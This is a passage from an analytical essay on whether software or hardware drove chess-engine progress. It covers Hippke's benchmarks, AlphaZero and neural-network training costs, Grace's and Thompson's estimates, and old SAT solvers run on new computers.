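Kasparov's level therefore falls between 1989 and 1995 at the faster pace, and before 1989 at the pace of the Deep Blue match. The 1997 date may come from confusing positions per move with positions per second. Hippke took 200,000 positions per second as typical of 2000 and 100 million as typical of 2022. On a steady trend between those points, computers reach 83,000 positions per second in 1997, but the table's 83,000 is positions per move. His first post has a similar problem. Its raw data labels as MIPS the same numbers that the revision lists as thousands of positions per move, so the often-quoted requirement of 68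 MIPS is only a rough label.

A date before 1989 is still hard to accept at face value. If the top of the table is too flat by about 150 points, Stockfish 8 needs about 184,000 positions per move, which a 386 could just search in three minutes. The CCRL scale is also not firmly tied to human ratings. If it runs 200 points too high as well, the requirement rises to about 1.1 million positions per move, or 5,900 per second at three minutes a move, which the 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 could still manage. Even with these fairly pessimistic corrections, the overhang remains about ten years, though no strong human ever played Stockfish 8 on such a machine.

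Hippke warns that the speeds for the oldest computers could be off by a factor of a few. He had to recompile Stockfish 8 for their simpler instruction sets, and the result runs inefficiently. The Pentium III uses about 3,900 clock cycles per position, the 75 MHz Pentium 12,000 and the 386 33,000. A programmer writing specifically for a 386 could probably recover some of the lost speed, so the measured overhang understates what was possible on the old hardware.

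### The champion of 1995

Christiano had suggested Fritz as the old engine because it won the 1995 world computer championship on an ordinary computer. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Fritz's machine as a 90 MHz Pentium. Fritz tied for first with 4 points out of 5, half a point ahead of a Deep Blue prototype, and won the playoff. Five games and a playoff are too few to measure its strength precisely, but Fritz was clearly one of the best programs of its time on a typical computer.

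Christiano used Hippke's results to estimate that modern software would have won the 1995 title with about 50 times less computing power than Fritz used. He chose Stockfish 8, from a few generations before neural networks, so that the comparison would count only the computing power used during the game and not the computing power needed to train a network. He estimated that modern hardware contributed a gain of well over 1,000-fold, so at the 1995 level of play, better software mattered several times less than faster computers.

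A rough check using Hippke's figures supports Christiano's estimate of a 50-fold software gain. Rebel 6, another leading program of the period, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 reaches that rating by searching about 16,000 positions per move, and such a Pentium could search about 1.3 million in three minutes. The software gain is therefore about 85-fold, or 57-fold after correcting for the flat top of the table. The hardware estimate is also sound, because Stockfish 8 runs about 11,500 times as fast on a good 2021 processor as on the 75 MHz Pentium.

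Christiano added that the ranking reverses if the target is the 2015 level of play. Software then accounts for most of the progress because, he wrote, old algorithms basically cannot be scaled up to modern performance. He also noted that the software ratio would be far larger with Deep Blue as the old machine. As with Deep Junior, though, part of that ratio already existed in 1997 between Deep Blue and the commercial programs.

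### Old engines on new computers

Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He could not use Fritz, because versions before 2001 lacked the interface that modern test programs require, so he used Rebel 6, which its author had adapted. Running overnight on a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish.

A complete loss sets only a lower limit on the gap. If the result rules out a true rate above three draws per 1,000 games, Stockfish is at least about 1,130 Elo points stronger. The rating lists put Stockfish 13 at 3544 and Rebel at 2415, a difference of 1,129, but Rebel's rating comes from games on a Pentium, so the new machine should have made it much stronger and narrowed the gap. Either the extra speed helped Rebel very little in fast games, or the program that connected it to the test software slowed it down, or the Elo formula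 is inaccurate for opponents this unequal. Hippke did not test how much more thinking time Rebel would need to catch up, so the computing power required is unknown.

Hippke therefore turned to the shorter interval between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, over which software improved 32-fold (he gives a range of 30 to 35) and hardware eightfold. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. He concluded from this that faster hardware explains 30% to 50% of the rating progress, and better algorithms the rest.

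The range comes from two measurements of the gap between the versions. The Stockfish team's tests of its own versions against each other add up to 631 points, but the versions are 379 points apart on the CCRL list, where they play many different engines. The 189 points are 30% of the first figure and 50% of the second. Hippke also measured the 189 points in games between Stockfish versions, so they are probably inflated in the same way as the 631, and 30% is the fairer comparison.

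Hardware's share may be even lower than 30%. The 631-point gap is between versions running on equal hardware, so it includes no hardware gain. Adding the 189 points from hardware brings total progress to 820 points, and hardware's share of that is 23%. If the 379-point gap is also for equal hardware, the share is 33% instead of 50%. Counting doublings of computing power avoids the inflated ratings, and by that measure hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

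Before these tests, Hippke predicted in the discussion of Christiano's proposal that software would account for about 70%. He assumed that computers became 400 times as fast in eight years, but the processors he later compared differed in speed by a factor of eight. He also overestimated the software gain in rating points, so the errors largely cancelled in the ratio.

Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a hobbyist test from April 2026, gives a larger factor. Houdini 6, a leading engine of 2017, had 15 minutes per game and Stockfish 18 had nine seconds, with increments in the same proportion. Stockfish won by 65½ to 34½, so the software gain between them was more than 100-fold. Another forum member objected that Houdini 6 was derived from Stockfish's code, but that matters little here and makes the test resemble one between two versions of the same engine. In a follow-up at the same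 odds against 20 modern engines, Houdini had scored 52.5% after 240 games. A gain of about 100-fold therefore seems typical of the strongest engines of the 2020s.

### Memory, books, endgame tables and fast games

Engines keep a table in memory of positions they have already searched, to avoid searching them twice. In his first test, Hippke gave Stockfish 8 the same amount of memory at every speed, which favored the oldest computers. The Stockfish project's measurements suggest that this hardly affected the result. In games with a minute per side, Stockfish 15.1 examined about 1.6 million positions per move. Cutting its table from 64 MB to 16 MB did not measurably weaken it, but cutting the table to 1 MB lowered its rating by 48 points. If the memory needed is proportional to the number of positions examined, an engine that examines 83,000 per move needs less than 1 MB, which a home computer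 of the early 1990s had.

Endgame tables store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Hippke thought they were worth about 50 points, but *Useful data* reports a gain of only 14 to 17 points for Stockfish versions 6 to 11 with six-piece tables, and under 3 points for version 15. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* reports a difference indistinguishable from zero for version 17.1 over 50,000 games. At 70 points per doubling of computing power, even 50 points equal only a 1.6-fold increase. Hippke also considers the influence of opening books small and estimates that letting an engine think during its opponent's turn is like giving it 30% more time. None of these can account for much of a 50-fold gain.

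Developers of recent engines also used very large numbers of test games to decide which changes to keep, and programmers in 1995 could not have run that many. This advantage is harder to remove than neural networks, because choosing Stockfish 8 excludes the networks but keeps everything learned from the games. Nobody has yet excluded this knowledge or measured its effect, as Christiano wanted to do because including it overstates what human research alone achieved.

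The restriction to fast games is more serious. Hippke compared Stockfish 3 and 13 only in games of about 30 seconds or less, and he assumed that longer games would give the same factor. This is doubtful, because the factor rose with game length in the comparison between versions 14 and 17. The 32-fold gain could be considerably larger at tournament speed.

That comparison also shows why a ratio of computing power is a better measure than a rating difference. With ten seconds per side, version 17 led version 14 by 165 points when games began from unbalanced openings and by 108 when they began from ordinary ones. The ratio of thinking times that made the two engines equal changed much less, from about 6.5 to 5.3. Ordinary openings produce more draws, which shrink the rating difference but leave the score at 50% when the engines are evenly matched.

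### Software gain per decade

To convert a software gain of S over n years into a rate per decade, raise it to the power 10/n.

| Engines compared | Software gain | Years | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at the 1995 level | 50x | about 20 | 7x |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, fast games | 32x | 8 | 76x |
| Houdini 6 and Stockfish 18 | over 100x | about 8 | over 300x |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, ten-second games | 6x | 3.2 | 280x |
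| Stockfish 14 and 17, one-minute games | 16x (extrapolated) | 3.2 | 6,000x |

Some of this enormous spread comes from extrapolating a 3.2-year gain to a full decade. The gain has to be raised to roughly the third power, which magnifies any error. If the factor of 16 were really 12, the figure for the decade would fall from 6,000 to about 2,500. There is also no reason to expect the next seven years to match three unusually productive ones.

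The periods also differ in what programmers invented. Stockfish 12's switch to a neural network contributes to every row except the first and the last two. Versions 14 and 17 both had networks, but the networks kept improving between the two releases.

The level of play is the other large influence. In the first row, the new engine had to play only as well as the 1995 champion, while searching very few positions. In the remaining rows, the old engine had to match a newer one on a modern computer. These are Christiano's two matches, and the difference between them includes the adaptation he wanted to isolate. No one has measured that adaptation separately, because the first row and the others use different engines from different years.

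Hippke's data do allow a rough estimate with the same new engine in both cases. He dates the first PC program above human level to 2005, when Shredder 9 ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. Judging by its speed on the Pentium III, Stockfish 8 would examine about 55 million positions in three minutes on that Athlon. It needs only 83,000 to 184,000 to play at 2850, so the gain over Shredder is 300-fold to 660-fold in eleven years. Over Rebel 6, which is ten years older than Shredder 9, Stockfish 8 gained only 57-fold to 85-fold at the 2415 level. Stockfish 8 runs poorly on a Pentium, which explains a factor of about three in this difference. The rest suggests that its improvements are worth much more at Kasparov's level than several hundred points below it, although some of the remaining difference could come from errors in aligning the rating lists.

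The choice of software rate affects a forecast most when hardware does not improve. A tenfold compute gap then closes in 11.8 years if software improves 7x per decade and in 5.3 years if it improves 76x. These times fall on either side of the working example's ten-year horizon. If hardware also doubles every 18 months, the gap closes in 3.5 years at the lower rate and 2.6 years at the higher one. A thousandfold gap then takes 10.5 and 7.7 years.

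A forecaster in 1995 who needed a machine ten times as powerful as the best PC would have done better with a rate near 7x, which comes from computers of that time, than with the higher rates, which come from machines thousands of times as fast. But 7x is an average over two decades at the playing strength of the 1995 champion. The several-hundredfold gain over Shredder suggests that 7x is too low for programs already near Kasparov's strength.

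## Neural-network engines and the cost of training them

Up to Stockfish 8, people wrote an engine's evaluation function and adjusted its weights, and the engine did its computing during the game. Since 2017 the strongest engines have evaluated positions with neural networks, which are formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (parameters). A computer sets these parameters by working through huge collections of positions. This training happens before the first game, so positions per second and thinking time don't include the computing it uses, and a forecaster has to decide whether to count it.

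### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess and random parameters. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the network rates as likely, that have done well so far and that few earlier simulations have tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of every move on the line. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried.

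In training, AlphaZero plays itself with 800 simulations per move. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to bring its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and its predicted game results closer to the actual ones. A better network improves the next search, which supplies better targets for training.

Averaging evaluations over thousands of positions suits a network that is usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong, because the errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search instead passes single values up the tree, so one large error can decide the move.

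AlphaZero's training took nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play 44 million games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the parameters. For matches, AlphaZero needed one machine with four TPUs.

In AlphaZero's training, 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds, a rate of 20,000 positions per second. Four TPUs at that rate would examine 80,000 per second, which is the speed Silver and colleagues report for match play, so each TPU probably examined positions at the same rate in training and match play. At that rate, 5,000 TPUs examine about 3.2 trillion positions in nine hours. AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions in the minute it had for each match move, so its training games took as much computing as about 675,000 match moves.

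AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish 8, which ran on 64 processor threads and examined 70 million positions per second, 875 times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network did far more computation on each position, so that factor is not a software gain. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest, a lead of 100 rating points. The true gap was probably smaller, because Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for the positions it had already searched, although it examined about 4.2 billion per move. Relative to the size of the search, that is less memory than the 1 MB table that weakened Stockfish 15.1 in the project's own test.

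### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, and volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero. A distributed network of contributors trains it continuously, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues say in *Chessformer* (2026) that generating the games takes by far the most computation in this kind of training, because each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations.

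Their own work reused games from a Leela training run of April 2024 instead of generating new ones. The resulting 191-million-parameter network made Leela more than 100 points stronger than an earlier network of similar size did. A forecaster who counted only the final training run would miss most of the computing used to produce the network.

Leela with networks of this type has beaten Stockfish in a knockout cup and finished first in two other events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, but Stockfish has the stronger overall record. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the April 2026 CCRL list. By version 17, Stockfish had also won the championship's main league nine times in a row. Neither comparison holds computing power equal, because Leela runs best on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs.

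Training now takes much less computing power. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random values in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. The run used about 100 billion simulations, a thirtieth of AlphaZero's estimated total. The two programs never played each other, so this ratio does not measure how much training software has improved.

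Braun measured the network's strength at several search budgets against Stockfish 13, using a published calibration to convert the scores into ratings.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (the network's first choice) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 41 |

The gains shrink, as they do for older engines. If these engine ratings match the human scale, searching ten times as much adds 189 points just above Kasparov's rating, close to the 200 points for a tenfold increase in the working example.

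### The small network in Stockfish

In August 2020, Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers had first developed NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess.

The network's inputs describe which pieces stand on which squares. Its first and largest layer adds up a column of numbers for each input that applies. An ordinary move changes only a few inputs, so the engine updates the sum by subtracting the columns for the piece's old square and adding those for the new one. It recalculates only the small later layers in full. An ordinary processor can do this fast enough to search millions of positions per second.

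Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over the old evaluation in 60,000 games of about ten seconds per side, and 89 points in 40,000 longer games on eight threads. The new version gained strength even though it searches half as many positions per second as the old one, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the whole release is about 130 points stronger than version 11.

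The Stockfish project measured a gain of 73 points per doubling of thinking time, and at that rate 93 points correspond to a software gain of about 2.4-fold. The gap widened as the networks improved. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker when the team deleted it in August 2023. That corresponds to a software gain of about elevenfold, so in three years this one change supplied the full tenfold gain that the working example requires, at least for engines far above human level.

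The computation used to train Stockfish's networks is less visible than AlphaZero's. The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching to moderate depth with its hand-written evaluation, so they condensed the results of those searches. The test games used to develop hand-written engines also take computation that is easy to overlook. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

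### Chess without search

If training can replace some of the search, it might replace all of it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested whether it can. The team took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. The team then trained a 270-million-parameter network on 128 TPUs to predict the labels. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

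The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans on Lichess, and the label "grandmaster-level" is based on this rating. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions that a program would play on, because the two groups' ratings are not comparable, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

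The program also used separate code to check for draws by repetition, because the network could not see earlier positions. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network tended to switch between winning plans, so when its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for all such networks. Online ratings are well above tournament ratings, and none of the networks has played humans at classical time limits. The only other evidence they found from games against humans is a Leela network's 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). If there were no draws, a player rated 2400 would win all five games against a 2100 opponent about 44% of the time.

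Ratings from engine matches also disagree. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same 270-million-parameter network at 2505 and its 136-million-parameter version at 2584, although the larger one did better in the original tournament. Getting better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make a network better at games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles, but its rating fell by about 260 points.

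The experiment shows that a network can replace much of a search. How much it improved software efficiency is harder to assess, because the team was not trying to save computation. Its program uses about 427 billion arithmetic operations to score every legal move. Monroe and colleagues report a slightly higher rating for their Leela network with one evaluation of 7.6 billion operations, a 56th as much. Most of that saving probably predates 2026, because an older Leela network scored 2292 with one evaluation per move in the 2024 tournament, about the same as the larger program's 2299.

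### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search during play a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could make the game harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. On the 9×9 board, he varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and looked for combinations of training and search that gave the same strength.

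Ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected extra computation during play to be the more efficient way to gain strength. His explanation for the difference is that a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

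The exchange rate was measured on one board size in one game, so applying it to chess is a guess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't confirm the rate.

If it did hold for a player with AlphaZero's computing requirements that needed ten times as much computing power during play, training would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1/log₁₀ 15), or about 7.1, to make the extra search unnecessary. In units of one match move at present speed, training would rise from 675,000 to about 4.8 million. A six-game match of 250 moves would take 2,500 units at ten times the search, so for one match a larger playing machine would require far less computing power than extra training. Extra training would require less in total once the engine had played about 460,000 moves, or roughly 10,000 games.

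A match machine and a free engine with millions of users should therefore divide their computing differently. Computing a move within a few minutes requires a fast machine, while training can run for longer on an existing one. AlphaZero's training would have taken 64 hours instead of nine on the same 5,000 TPUs.

### Could a 1997 team have had the network?

*Measuring hardware overhang* tests how a neural-network engine might perform on old hardware. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed, and that Stockfish 8 would need about half the computing power for the same rating. Even without counting the computing power used to train it, the network would have had no advantage on a PC of that time. He warned that neural engines lose more than classical ones on slow processors, and that old machines may lack the memory for larger networks.

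The estimate probably favors Leela too much. Braun's network takes roughly 0.8 billion operations per position, because it uses each of its 6.32 million parameters in a multiplication and an addition for most of the 64 squares. A Pentium that completes at most one such operation per clock cycle could evaluate about 45 positions in three minutes, and even with 100 positions the network plays at a rating of only 2456. A smaller network might not help. Braun compressed a network to a thirteenth of its size and found that it matched the original only when it searched 13 times as many positions, which cancels the saving in computation.

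Deep Blue's host supercomputer, without its chess chips, ran at 11.38 billion operations per second. It could have evaluated about 2,500 positions in three minutes, enough for Braun's network to play at a rating between 2925 and 3114. If those ratings are roughly comparable with human ones, and the processors could share the search efficiently, then IBM already had enough computing power in 1997 to beat Kasparov using Braun's network, a file of about 25 MB, and no special chess chips.

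Producing the file, however, would have taken the host about 220 years, at 0.8 billion operations for each of 100 billion simulations. This estimate is somewhat too high because the early part of Braun's run used a smaller network, but it leaves out the earlier runs that led to the final method. A team would have done better to wait for a faster computer than to start at once. The table assumes that the team buys one machine of the same class and that speed doubles every 18 months.

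| Computer bought in | Years of training | Network ready in |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 220 | 2217 |
| 2002 | 22 | 2024 |
| 2007 | 2.2 | 2009 |
| 2012 | 0.2 | 2012 |

The earliest possible finish is in 2009, twelve years later than if training required no computation. By comparison, assuming that software improved as fast as hardware, rather than not at all, moved the date for a tenfold gap by only two and a half years. A richer team could have bought a faster machine, but a forecast that ignores training is still wrong by years.

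Whether the network counts as a software gain depends on what the forecaster wants to know. It counts if the question is how well the computers of 1997 could have played with the best possible program, known as the question of hardware overhang, because the network would have run on them. If the question is how soon programmers would produce such a program, the network counts only if they could also have afforded to train it. Christiano's rule for opening books sets the same condition, which excludes both AlphaZero and Braun's network from a comparison with 1997.

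The rule may not exclude a small network like Stockfish's first ones. Deep Blue could have labelled 10 million positions in 28 hours by spending a hundredth of a second on each. Researchers of the time tried learned evaluations, with modest results. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, a 1995 program that won 13% of its games against the free engine GnuChess, and note that neural networks in alpha-beta engines had never been able to compete with faster hand-written evaluations. Updating only the inputs that a move changes solved much of that speed problem, and the idea did not depend on a faster computer.

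## Whether software lagged hardware, and why

If an idea like the updatable network did not depend on faster computers, programmers could have developed it much earlier, and chess software may have fallen behind the machines it ran on. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, held a strong version of this view. In *Hardware vs Software*, a forum discussion from about 2008, michiguel quotes a post saying that Hyatt did not believe software had played a serious role in the rise of engine ratings. Dirt, in the same discussion, quotes Hyatt's estimate that computers had become about 200 times as fast in ten years. An opponent replied that pruning had cut the effective branching factor from 40 to 6, but that saving comes from alpha-beta, which programs had used since the 1960s, so it does not count as progress from those ten years. Another participant, krazyken, thought hardware was clearly ahead of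 new search techniques but was unsure whether it was ahead of all software improvements combined.

### Three measures of the same progress

Whether software lagged hardware also depends on how a forecaster measures the gains from each. Suppose an old engine plays at a rating of 2400 on an old computer and gains 40 points each time the computer's speed doubles. A new engine needs only 1/32 of that computer's power to play at 2400, and it gains 60 points per doubling. A new computer is 1,024 times as fast as the old one, or ten doublings.

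On the new computer, the old engine reaches 2800 and the new engine 3300. On the old computer, the new engine reaches 2700. To play at 3300, the old engine would need a machine 12.5 doublings faster than the new computer.

| Measure | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in computing power at the old level, 2400 | 1,024x | 32x |
| Gain in computing power at the modern level, 3300 | 1,024x | 5,800x |
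| Rating points, if the computer changes first | 400 | 500 |
| Rating points, if the engine changes first | 600 | 300 |

Software progress is far behind hardware progress when measured at the old level of play, but far ahead at the modern level. Software's share of the 900 points gained is 56% or 33%, depending on which improvement is counted first. Both differences follow from the assumption that the new engine gains more points from each doubling of computing power. If both engines gained 60 points per doubling, software would reduce the computing power needed 32-fold at every level of play, contribute 300 points in either order and lag hardware on every measure.

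Software clearly lagged hardware at the playing strength of 1995, reducing the computing power needed to play at that level about 50-fold while hardware improved well over a thousandfold. Measured in rating points, however, software probably contributed at least as much as hardware, even in the order of counting that favours it least. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On the same computer at three minutes a move, Stockfish 8 would rate near 3200 according to Hippke's table, or near 3050 after correcting for the table's flat top. Better software was therefore worth roughly 650 to 800 points. The 11,500-fold hardware gain is 13.5 doublings, which add about 400 points at Regan's figure of 30 per doubling and about 800 at 60.

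Nobody has measured how much computing power a 1995 engine would need to play at a modern level. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* makes this kind of comparison for 2013 to 2021, when software gained 32-fold and hardware eightfold. Software's lead would be smaller if measured at the 2013 level of play, but it may not disappear. The gap between Stockfish 14 and 17 shrank from 16-fold to sixfold in faster games, and a proportional reduction would turn 32-fold into twelvefold, which is still more than hardware's eightfold. The evidence that software lagged hardware is therefore good for the playing strength of the 1990s, measured over the following two decades, but it does not extend to chess progress in general.

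### Grace's estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the best-known estimate of how much hardware and software each contributed. Grace looked at chess, Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning, along with some evidence on logic problems, and concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware improves a hundredfold in a decade and software goes through half as many doublings, software improves tenfold.

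For chess, Grace collected ratings from the Swedish list, two other engine lists and historical estimates going back to the 1960s. The best programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades. She then estimated how much of this gain came from faster computers and credited the rest to software. Her estimates of the hardware contribution were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

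The result depends almost entirely on how many Elo points each doubling of computing power adds. The table assumes the standard hardware trend and a total gain of 50 Elo points a year.

| Elo per doubling | Points a year from hardware | Points a year left for software | Software gain relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 150% |
| 37.5 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 33 | 17 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
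| 75 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Grace's headline range corresponds to 37.5 to 50 rating points per doubling of computing power. Levy and Newborn had cited the progress of the best programs between 1978 and 1989 to support the old rule of 200 points per ply, or 77 per doubling. Grace objected that their figure left almost no room for software progress. As evidence that software did matter, she found that Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware.

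Grace also used the Swedish list's change of computers in 2008. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. She allowed 30 to 60 points for each doubling of cores and about 30 for the operating system, which left at most 30 for doubling the processor speed. She considered these numbers close to the forum rules of thumb, which are 60 points for doubling speed and 40 for doubling cores, but her figure for speed is at most half of the forum's. Taken literally, her figure would make software the larger contributor.

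Grace advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, because people write about fast-improving fields and work on improving what they can easily measure. In her data, for example, solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions. But one of the problems that a researcher picked afterwards to illustrate progress took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear what hardware he used. Chess is less open to this objection because forecasters singled it out long before they knew how fast programs would improve. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50% to 100% range but marks it "low confidence", and notes that nobody has updated the findings since 2013.

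### Computing power as the explanation

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a conclusion more favourable to hardware. They studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and reported that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement. For chess, they gathered programs from 1957 to 2019, with ratings from games against humans until 2006 and from computer championships afterwards. A straight line fitted to 31 programs gives

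Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed is therefore associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling, so speed has to grow exponentially for the rating to rise steadily. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, including algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

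The equation gives poor predictions for some of the machines that matter most here. It rates Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second, at 3087, more than 200 points above most estimates of its strength. For Pocket Fritz 4, which ran on a phone and searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second, the equation predicts a rating of about 2120, but even the previous year's version performed at about 2650. That gap is well beyond the equation's typical error of 180 points, and the obvious explanation is better software.

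Positions per second also depends partly on the program. Stockfish became stronger when it adopted a neural network that halved its speed, and the equation would count that change as a loss of computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. A search method that helps only on a fast computer would therefore count as hardware progress in their estimate, but as software progress when a new engine plays an old one on a modern machine.

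### Why the shares are unstable

Hardware and software both improved almost every year, and a line fitted to one of them absorbs the effect of the other. Suppose each doubling of speed truly adds b points, software adds c points a year, and speed doubles k times a year. Ratings then rise by bk + c points a year. Someone who plots ratings against doublings of speed finds a slope of

(bk + c) / k = b + c/k

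If each doubling of computing power adds 40 points (b = 40), computing power doubles two-thirds of a time per year (k = 2/3), and software adds 27 points a year (c = 27), then hardware and software each contribute about 27 points a year. The points lie close to a straight line with a fitted slope of about 80 points per doubling. A researcher could conclude that computing power explains nearly all the progress, although it caused only half. The percentage of variation explained measures how closely ratings and speed rose together, which doesn't show how ratings would have changed if speed had stood still.

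The calendar year would predict engine ratings nearly as well as computing power does. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the rise in ratings from the mid-1960s to 2011 as strikingly linear. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of chess speed.

In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues removed the common trend by comparing changes from one program to the next. In this test, a tenfold speedup was associated with only 93 more rating points, with a standard error of 55, and speed explained just 3% of the variation. They write that the relationship is statistically significant in every area, but the chess estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

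In their data, speed grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. If a tenfold increase in speed adds 242 points, hardware supplied 34 of the 37.6 points, or 90%. If it adds 93 points, hardware supplied 13, or 35%. The 93-point figure is probably too low, because errors in individual ratings and speeds obscure small changes and because programmers need time to exploit a new computer. Even so, the data are compatible with hardware supplying about a third of the progress or nearly all of it.

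Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting a hardware estimate from the total gain. This method avoids fitting two trends at once, but its result depends heavily on which total is used. If hardware adds 27 points a year, software's share is 47% of a 50-point annual gain and 29% of a 37.6-point gain. The historical record reasonably supports either total.

### Old solvers on new computers

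Changing the computer and the program separately avoids this problem. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this with solvers and computers about twenty years apart. It tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

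| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer beat the old solvers on the new one, 94 to 80. The two groups tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers succeeds. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, which is evidence against a general software lag.

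The table also shows how much the order of counting can matter in a real case. From the upper left cell to the lower right, the number of problems solved rises by 138. Better solvers account for 41 of these (30%) if the solvers change first, and for 111 (80%) if the computer changes first. The shares differ because the new solvers made much better use of the fast computer than the old ones did. Grasp, one of the old solvers, solved 73 problems on the slow computer and only 76 on the fast one.

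Some features of the test favour the new solvers. Developers had often tuned solvers on this problem set, and the test used only one processor core at a time, so the modern machine's other cores went unused. The result is also a count of problems solved within a time limit, which doesn't convert directly into computing power saved.

Grace lists other fields where software did even better. For one class of linear optimisation problems, algorithms became 3,300 times as fast and computers 1,600 times as fast. In simulations of magnetic materials from 1970 to 1995, faster computers contributed a factor of a thousand and better methods a factor of ten million. The second example comes from a report arguing for more support for such simulations, so it is probably far from typical.

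### What a slow machine leaves to save

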